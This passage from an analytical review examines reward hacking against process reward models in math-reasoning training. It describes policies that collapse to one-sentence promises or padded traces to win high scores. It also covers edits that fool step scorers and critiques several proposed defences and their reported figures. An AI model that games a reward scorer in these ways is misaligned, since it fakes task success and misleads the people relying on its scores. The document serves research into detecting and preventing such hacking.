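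With Skywork's PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. Even if every trace with a correct answer scored 1.0, the wrong ones must have averaged at least 0.79. If the reward had accurately estimated the chance of a correct answer, the average reward would have been about 0.04.

With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, a promise to solve it step by step. Like PURE's policies, it earned a high minimum score with a near-empty reply, even though this PRM had resisted the earlier search for added text that would raise its scores.

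The low accuracy is less informative than the high reward because the 1.5-billion-parameter policy could hardly solve AIME problems before training. A policy that almost never reaches a right answer has little correct work for any reward to reinforce. A control run that rewarded right answers would show how much the policy's accuracy could have improved. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, stronger policies given easier problems did improve with PRM rewards alone before the collapse.

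Tiwari and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the Skywork reward came from style. They took traces from the trained policy on the 2025 problems, had them reworded without changing the mathematics and scored them again:

| Traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395. Rewording then lowered it by 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169, which is 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style and the remaining 57% to content. The content share could come from anything that rewording leaves in place, such as more steps or a more elaborate method. It doesn't reflect better mathematics, because the policy still solved almost nothing.

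The 43% seems inconsistent with the paper's finding that rewording barely changes PRM scores. In the editing tests, rewording lowered scores from Skywork's PRM by only 0.02 on average, less than an eighth of the drop here. One reason may be that the editing tests used the 7-billion-parameter version, while the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which had also been much easier to fool with added text. Another may be that the editing tests used ordinary traces. A policy trained against a PRM picks up phrasing that the PRM scores highly, so rewording has more of it to remove.

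The training method makes such collecting easy. Tiwari and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek also used for R1. It samples several traces for the same problem and gives trace i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

which determines how strongly the update favours that trace. Suppose seven of eight traces score 0.30 and the eighth scores 0.31. Its advantage is 2.65, exactly the same as if it had scored 1.0. If the other traces are tied, a tiny preference for one turn of phrase pushes the policy as hard as a real difference in quality.

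The experiment also needs a control, because nobody reported the scores of reworded traces from the untrained policy. If rewording also lowers those scores by 0.02, the style share falls from 43% to about 38%. If it lowers them much more, perhaps because it introduces mistakes, the 43% would be weak evidence about what the policy learned.

### Bonuses that sum to zero

When the training problems have known answers, a simple adjustment can stop step rewards from outweighing the reward for the final answer. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, subtract the trace's mean step score from each step's score. The rolls trace has a mean of 0.55, so its step rewards become 0.35, 0.25, −0.35 and −0.25. These add up to zero, as they do for a trace of any length. The total reward therefore equals the reward for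 the final answer, and padding cannot change which trace is best.

The step rewards can still guide learning by marking where in the trace the policy did better or worse than its own average. But a trace that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel earns the same total as a fully correct trace. The method prevents reward hacking by giving the PRM no influence on which traces earn the most, so the PRM can't favor sound solutions over lucky ones, which is one of the main reasons for training it. The method also keeps the best policy the same but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

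ADOPS, a second method by Forbes and colleagues, changes step rewards less. It lowers the step rewards of wrong-answer traces and raises those of right-answer traces, but only as much as needed to keep every right answer ahead of the wrong ones.

Both methods were tested on a labelled dataset, and no policy was trained. The data contain about 84,000 traces for 5,750 questions from many subjects, with each line marked as good (+1) or bad (−1). The test was whether, for each question, the traces with the highest total reward were the ones with the right answer. The table shows two kinds of mismatch as a percentage of all traces.

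| Step reward | Wrong answer, but highest total | Right answer, but not the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.2 | 44.8 |
| Delta | 13.5 | 0.6 |
| Mean subtracted | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ADOPS | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros for subtracting the mean follow from the arithmetic and would appear with any data. The 44.8% is less alarming than it looks because it counts a short trace with the right answer as a mismatch if a longer one with more good lines outranks it, even when the longer one is also right. The 3.2% more directly measures how often a wrong trace ranked highest.

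Delta's 13.5% may not apply to Gao and colleagues' own training. Forbes and colleagues count a right answer as 1, and the first line adds or subtracts 1, so a trace with a wrong answer and a good first line can outrank one with a right answer and a bad first line. In Gao and colleagues' settings, this could not happen because a right answer was worth 5 and the first step's score lay between 0 and 1.

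### Rewards tied to the final answer

Conditional Reward Modeling aims to make step rewards safe without known answers during the policy's training. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a scorer to predict h(t), the probability that the trace goes wrong at step t given that it was still sound before. Going wrong means that the trace can no longer lead to the right answer. The chance that the whole trace is sound is the product

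S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). Adding up the rewards gives log S, so the total has a clear meaning, which a sum of ordinary PRM scores lacks.

These rewards are never positive, so extra steps can't increase the total. If 1 − h(t) equals the step scores in the rolls trace, its total is −3.14. Adding ten restatements scored 0.9 each lowers the total to −4.20. The total for the correct trace, with four steps scored 0.95 each, is −0.21.

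The scorer learns from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Training pushes S towards 1 for traces with right answers and towards 0 for traces with wrong answers. For the wrong ones, it also teaches the scorer to place the failure at the labelled step. In a best-of-128 test on MATH problems, a scorer trained without these locations reached 38.2%, compared with 47.6% for one trained with a tenth of them and 56.6% for one trained with all of them.

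Zhang, Shan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and tested it on six benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Reward | Without known answers | With known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | – | 43.7 |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| PRIME | – | 44.5 |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | 48.5 | 49.7 |

When the policy was trained with the ordinary PRM, its reward rose sharply while its accuracy fell, and its traces filled with repeated text. Conditional Reward Modeling avoided these problems and, without any known answers, beat the reward for correct answers by almost five points. Part of that lead comes from the 2024 AIME set, which has only 30 problems, of which it solved 43.3%. Without that set, the lead is about three points.

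The result needs independent confirmation. PURE without known answers did slightly worse here than training on right answers alone, but slightly better in Cheng and colleagues' tests of the same starting model. The two groups used different training problems, so choices like this may affect how methods compare.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues justify their reward with a theorem about reward shaping, which guarantees that step rewards of a certain form leave the best policy unchanged when they supplement a true reward. Without known answers, no true reward remains, and the policy maximises the scorer's estimate of S. It can still exploit any error in that estimate. A one-line reply with h close to zero would earn almost 0, the highest possible total. Their policy did not end up giving such replies during the reported training, perhaps because the scorer had learned to tie S to the final answer,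 but the formula does not rule this out.

### Reasons to keep looking at the steps

The policies in these experiments have at most 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes the choices behind one much larger system, but its reasons aren't evidence of how other developers reward their largest models in 2026.

Rewards for final answers also have a weakness, which helps explain the continued interest in step rewards. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on 40 kinds of puzzle and math task, rewarding only the answer. Before and after training, they measured how much the model's answer changed when they cut its written reasoning short, and whether a second model, GPT-4o-mini, reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did with the question as well.

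The 3-billion-parameter model became more accurate, but the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. On some tasks, the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning, and training it to answer directly worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Adding the two measures to the reward improved both without lowering final accuracy. But neither measure checks whether each step is correct. A model can depend heavily on a wrong step, and another model can follow that step to the same wrong answer.

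## Attempts to make step scoring harder to fool

A different reward formula can limit what a policy gains from a scoring error, but the scorer still makes the error. Several groups have therefore tried to repair the scorer itself by training it against planted errors, changing its loss, adjusting its internal activity or having it write out its checks. Most then tested whether the repaired scorer helps a model solve more problems, which gives little evidence of whether someone could fool it again.

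### Why ordinary accuracy is not enough

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate two goals for a verifier. The weaker one is to be wrong on at most a share ε of traces drawn at random from the same source as the training data. If one of |H| candidate verifiers is perfect, training succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ given

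(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

labelled traces. For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 1,840 traces.

Such a verifier is, in their words, "not secure against adaptive use". A solver that learns step 3 failed can keep replacing it until the verifier accepts. If each wrong attempt has a 1% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is about 63%. The real chance may be higher, because the rewritten traces may no longer resemble the verifier's training data.

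The stronger goal is a verifier that, on most problems, accepts no wrong trace. If each problem has only a few correct traces and the training data contain all of them, the number of problems needed still grows only with ln |H|, where |H| is the number of candidate verifiers. For a million candidates, ln |H| is about 14. If problems have many correct traces and the training data contain one chosen at random for each problem, the number needed can grow in proportion to |H|. The algorithm for that case accepts a step only if every candidate that fits the training data accepts it, so it tends to reject sound but unfamiliar reasoning.

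None of the repairs below has the stronger kind of guarantee, so the evidence for them has to come from attacking the repaired scorer again, preferably with knowledge of the repair. For example, Cheng and colleagues' policy learned to get around a filter for repetitive traces.

### Training against a generator of errors

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, build an attacker into the training. Their method, APRM, uses two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The generator takes a correct step from a reference solution to a MATH problem and rewrites it to contain an error. The PRM judges the result, and an automatic check decides who was right. The payoffs are:

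| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator gets | PRM gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Accepts | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Rejects | −1 | −1 |

Training alternates between the generator and the PRM, with five updates each. Half of the PRM's training steps are unedited reference steps. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older kinds of deceptive steps.

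The errors became subtler as training went on. One problem involves a die whose faces change depending on whether the first roll is odd or even. Early on, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated the chance of a 2 correctly for both cases (2/6 and 1/6) but took their plain average, 1/4. The even case is twice as likely, so the right answer is 2/9.

Subtle edits don't always have a higher payoff than blatant ones, though. Suppose a subtle edit leaves the step correct 40% of the time, fools the PRM 30% of the time and is caught the other 30%. Its expected payoff is −0.1, compared with 0 for a blatant error that the PRM always catches.

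The method depends on the automatic check, which first makes sure that the new step is close to the reference in length, wording and meaning. It then compares the two steps' formulas and values, and looks for illegal operations, broken theorem conditions and inconsistent units. But a step can differ from the reference and still be true. "Two thirds of 36 is 24" is as true as "a third of 36 is 12", yet a comparison of values could mark it wrong. If the PRM rightly accepted it, the generator would get +1 and the PRM −1. The generator can therefore gain reward from mistakes in the check as well as in the PRM. Juneja and colleagues don't report how often the check agrees with human readers.

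The closeness rule also limits what the PRM learns to resist, because the generator doesn't produce the kinds of edits that fooled other PRMs. A rewritten step must be between half and twice as long as the reference, so the generator can't shrink a full calculation to "Understand pattern". The generator also edits single steps, so it doesn't pad or reorder traces.

### The size of the gain

Juneja and colleagues tested APRM by using it to guide four solvers, with up to five candidates per step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the best earlier PRM in their comparison, which learned from tree search. The average gain calculated from their benchmark scores is smaller. The table shows APRM's accuracy minus ReST-MCTS's, in percentage points.

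| Solver | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.2 | +1.2 | +5.1 | +3.5 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | +4.7 | +5.7 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.8 | +4.1 | +6.4 | +1.3 | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.4 | +2.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| All four | −0.9 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.3 |

The average gain is 2.3 points. The averages printed in the preprint would give 4.6, so neither calculation gives 3.4. Most of those averages seem to give larger benchmarks more weight. If they all did, the earlier PRM's average with Gemma-3-27B should be 82.6, so the printed 72.6 is probably a misprint. With weights inferred from the other rows, the overall gain is 2.4 points.

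The misprint matters because Juneja and colleagues build an argument on it. They say that the earlier PRM falls 7.6 points behind a prompting method with this solver, as evidence that PRMs trained on fixed data lose their value as solvers improve. With the likely correct figure, it is 2.4 points ahead. The preprint also reports a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, where the scores give 3.1. The largest gain is on OlympiadBench. (The AIME25 and AMC columns may be swapped, judging by the scores' denominators, but this doesn't affect the averages.)

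A summary of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* for ICML 2026 repeats that the gains are largest on unfamiliar kinds of problem, but it gives no figures to confirm this. The claim fits the table, in which APRM never beats the earlier PRM on MATH500, the benchmark closest to its training data, but usually beats it on the other benchmarks.

Juneja and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B with a reward that added the sum of APRM's step scores to a reward for the right answer, which is the closest they come to a new attack. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks was 56.9%, compared with 52.5% when the earlier PRM supplied the scores and 49.8% with the answer reward alone. The policy didn't collapse, which is encouraging because summed step scores had ruined the policies in other groups' experiments, but the training settings may explain this, since the policy trained with the earlier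 PRM didn't collapse either. Juneja and colleagues don't say whether traces got longer or whether wrong ones scored higher after training.

APRM still misses some errors in solutions that weren't edited to fool it. In one trace, a solver applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs don't alternate. In another, it used Jensen's inequality, which needs a concave function, beyond the range where the function is concave. APRM accepted both. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too weak to produce such errors during training. If so, the PRM's defence is limited by the generator it trained against, which also fits their finding that a larger generator helped more than a larger PRM.

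### Comparing steps instead of grading them

PRISM, the training method proposed by Agrawal and colleagues, addresses the lean towards acceptance. The PRM sees a correct and an incorrect next step for the same partial trace, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Scores of 0.85 and 0.80 give the same loss as 0.25 and 0.20. This suits search, where only the ranking matters, but a score of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being correct.

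PRM800K yields about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues use later steps of the same trace as wrong next steps at an earlier position. For example, after the first step of a correct solution to the rolls problem, "36 − 12 = 24, so she has 24 rolls left" would count as a wrong next step. It is true, but it uses 36 and 12 before either has been calculated. This raises the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

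The training then goes from easy pairs to hard ones. It drops every pair in which the PRM scores the wrong step above the correct one, because Agrawal and colleagues consider those too difficult to learn from reliably. Only 132,000 pairs remain. The method therefore removes many of the cases that fooled the PRM most badly.

They applied PRISM to Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and measured the share of incorrect and correct PRMBench steps that it accepts:

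| Training | Incorrect steps accepted (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 69.3 | 95.4 |
| Usual loss, with later steps added | 67.0 | 94.0 |
| Pairwise loss, without later steps | 61.1 | 92.4 |
| Full PRISM | 47.1 | 87.3 |

Neither the added data nor the new loss achieves much of the effect alone. The PRM also rejects about two more correct steps for each additional incorrect step it catches, because correct steps are far more common in PRMBench. This can still be worthwhile for selection. By Agrawal and colleagues' precision figures, the share of accepted steps that are incorrect falls from 10.6% to 8.1%. Agrawal and colleagues also show that PRISM does better over a range of cut-offs, so it does more than lower scores in general.

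A breakdown by error type shows what the PRM learned. These are PRMScores before PRISM and after its last training stage:

| Planted error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| Missing condition | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| Redundant step | 49.1 | 53.5 |
| False statement | 71.7 | 73.8 |
| Plausible statement, subtly altered | 69.1 | 70.1 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 66.3 | 67.1 |
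| Contradiction of another step | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| False statement made with great confidence | 78.5 | 75.6 |

PRISM's largest gain by far is on circular reasoning, where a step may be true but out of place, much like the later steps used in training. Scores for false statements and contradictions either barely change or fall. PRISM seems to teach the PRM more about where a step belongs than about whether it is true.

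The ProcessBench results support this reading. After the third training stage, the share of errors the PRM located rose by 2 to 6 points in each part of the benchmark, but the share of correct traces it accepted fell by 3 to 13 points. The F1 score rose by 0.6 on GSM8K and fell by 0.2 to 1.9 on the other three parts, which doesn't support the abstract's claim of a general improvement.

Agrawal and colleagues report better results in best-of-n selection and guided search. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy using each PRM. The policy trained with PRISM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with the original PRM. On a set of AMC problems, it solved eight instead of three (9.6% versus 3.6%). It did slightly worse on two other benchmarks.

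Agrawal and colleagues don't give the policy's accuracy before training, so the comparison shows which PRM was better but not whether either one helped. The 15.8% the policy reached on MATH problems with PRISM looks low, since an older Qwen policy of the same size solved 24.9% in Gao and colleagues' experiments before any training on step scores. Agrawal and colleagues also didn't repeat the padding, reordering or text-search attacks on the repaired PRM. Reordering would be worth testing because a PRM trained to reject premature steps might also give lower scores to solutions with harmless changes of order.

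### Averaging out suspicious features

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026; a different group from PRMBench's) corrects the PRM's scores during search instead of retraining it. The paper's example of the problem is a step that limits x to 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and y to 4 ≤ y ≤ −4. No numbers satisfy these conditions, but the PRM scored the step 0.973 and the search ended in a wrong answer.

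Their explanation is that some features of a step's wording or length influence the score although they have nothing to do with correctness. To find them, they:

1. train sparse autoencoders on the PRM's internal activity;
2. label a set of steps, marking those that are wrong but score highly;
3. pick the features whose activity differs most between the marked steps and all the others.

During search, one method sets each step's suspicious feature to a range of values, has the PRM score every version, and averages the scores, weighting each by how common that value is. Suppose a feature appears in 30% of all steps, and a step would score 0.95 with it and 0.60 without it. The adjusted score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705 whether or not the step has the feature, so a policy gains nothing by adding it.

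The method assumes that the chosen features are irrelevant to correctness, but the selection doesn't test this. A feature common in highly scored wrong steps could also represent the error itself, or a type of problem on which the PRM does badly. If it represents the error, averaging would remove useful information.

Across three policies and two PRMs, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K, with a gain in all twelve comparisons. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores, so the choice of features matters. But the scores of the highly rated wrong steps fell by only about 0.04 on average. A drop that size would leave the impossible step at about 0.93.

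A small drop in score can change the outcome of a search when the candidates' scores are close, which may explain the gains. But it offers little protection when a policy is being trained. The list of features comes from mistakes the PRM makes on existing traces, and a policy trained on the adjusted scores could learn to exploit others. Song, Song and colleagues didn't test this.

### Three ways to flag an edited trace

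Shihab and colleagues tried to detect edited traces rather than improve how they are scored. They tested three simple defences on the Math-Shepherd PRM, with thresholds set on 1,000 unedited traces. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a defence ranks a random edited trace as more suspicious than a random unedited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Defence | Padded traces caught (%) | Reordered traces caught (%) | False alarms (%) | AUROC |
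|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion from a language model | 19 | 34 | 5–6 | 0.72 |
| Penalty for length | 13 | 22 | 4–5 | 0.63 |
| Unusual score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |

The best defence takes the lower of two scores for the edited trace, one from the PRM and one from a general Llama model that answers 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). It flags the trace if this score is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the original trace. In practice, a user who receives a padded trace from a policy has no original to compare it with.

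The rule also can't flag a trace if the Llama model answers 0, because the lower score is then 0 and can't exceed the original. In effect, the defence detects score inflation, so the 19% and 34% it catches are close to the 22.4% and 32.8% of traces that the two edits had inflated.

The length penalty subtracts 0.02 per step and then compares the result with the original in the same way. A padded trace gets a larger penalty, which makes a flag less likely. This may be why the defence catches fewer padded traces than reordered ones. Using the penalty to lower the score directly makes more sense. On the rolls trace, four restatements raised the mean by 0.175, and a penalty of 0.02 per step would remove 0.08 of that. Cancelling the gain would require 0.044 per step, which would also lower the score of a correct ten-step solution by 0.44.

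The third defence is meant to abstain when a trace's score is unusual compared with the scores of unedited traces. As defined in the paper, it abstains on unusually low scores, but successful attacks produce high ones. Abstaining on unusually high scores instead would probably catch little, because, as Shihab and colleagues observe, the edited traces stay within the normal range.

Detection rates this low help little when edits are rare. If one trace in a hundred were padded, the best defence would raise about 26 false alarms for each padded trace it caught. Shihab and colleagues also note that they did not adapt their edits to avoid the defences, so the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know the defences exist.

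### Verifiers that write out their checks

A generative verifier can redo a calculation before judging a step and use more computation on difficult steps. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, first tried this with general reasoning models and no extra training. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift the F1 score on ProcessBench by 3 to 4 points. Some checks never finished because the model got stuck in a loop, and in others it solved the problem itself instead of judging the solution.

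ThinkPRM was trained on only 1,000 checks of PRM800K solutions, with about 8,000 step labels in total. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Qwen, wrote the checks, and the researchers kept only those that were reasonably short and whose verdicts all matched the human labels. This training largely stopped the endless checking. ThinkPRM also beat conventional PRMs trained on about 712,000 labels by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench.

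The filter checks the verdicts but not the reasons given for them. Random verdicts on a four-step trace would match all four labels one time in 16, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious checks may remain. A written explanation is useful to readers, but the verdict may not depend on it.

GenPRM writes out its reasoning about a step, then writes and runs a short program to test it. A program checks arithmetic reliably, but it wouldn't necessarily catch the error in step 3 of the rolls trace, where the arithmetic is right. To catch that error, the verifier has to identify that the problem requires a third of the remainder and write a program that tests for it.

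Agrawal and colleagues' figures for PRMBench allow a rough comparison of these scorers. The last column is the ratio of the two acceptance rates. When a scorer accepts a step, the odds that the step is correct are multiplied by this ratio.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted (%) | Incorrect steps accepted (%) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 95.4 | 69.3 | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM, 7B | 83.3 | 49.1 | 1.7 |
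| Qwen PRM with PRISM, 7B | 87.3 | 47.1 | 1.9 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 52.3 | 26.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 41.8 | 2.0 |

All the newer scorers improve on Qwen's original PRM, but even the best only doubles the odds. ThinkPRM does slightly worse than the PRISM version on both acceptance rates, so written checks have no clear advantage on this benchmark. They may also create new weaknesses, since Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns can fool some generative verifiers. Khalifa and colleagues' main tests cover error detection, selection and search, not resistance to text written to mislead the verifier.

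DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing system that DeepSeek released in late 2025, uses a second model to check its verifier. The verifier reads a whole proof, lists the faults and gives a grade, and the second model judges whether those faults are real and justify the grade. This discourages the verifier from inventing faults to support a low grade. It doesn't reveal faults that the verifier failed to list, and those omissions matter most for score inflation.

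DeepSeek also trained the proof writer on the verifier's grades. It then used extra rounds of checking to label new proofs that were hard to judge, and trained the verifier on them. Of the fixes described here, this is the closest to attacking the verifier again after each update, because the verifier is repeatedly trained on proofs from a writer that has learned to score well with it. But the new labels come from the same kind of model, so if every check misses a fault, the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as sound.

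### Formal proof tools

Formal proof tools such as Lean replace the learned judge in the final check with a program. The statement and proof are written in a precise language, and the program confirms that each inference follows the rules. Confident wording, padding and repetition therefore don't affect the result.

Ordinary mathematical writing is hard to translate into the formal language. Balcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models weren't good enough to solve complex problems formally, and that even translating a problem's statement could be hard. The first point depends on the models available at the time and may no longer hold. The second is more fundamental, because Lean checks only the translation it receives. Suppose a model translates the rolls trace as the claim that (48 − 48/4) − 48/3 = 20. Lean can confirm this equation, but the baker actually has 24 rolls left.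 A person or another fallible model then has to find the mistake in the translation.

Checking a trace one step at a time with an automatic prover leaves many steps undecided. When the prover fails to prove a step, the step may be false, or the prover may not be good enough. Trying to prove the step's negation as well settles only some of these cases. Other steps, such as a decision to use symmetry, make no claim to prove. If a scorer accepts undecided steps, a policy can learn to write vague ones, and if it rejects them, it penalizes much ordinary mathematics.

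A policy that also writes the formal translation could learn to write statements that are easy to prove instead of faithful ones. A person can prevent this by fixing the formal statement in advance and requiring a complete formal proof. Such a proof is very hard to fake, but the check no longer covers the natural-language steps that PRMs were built to score.
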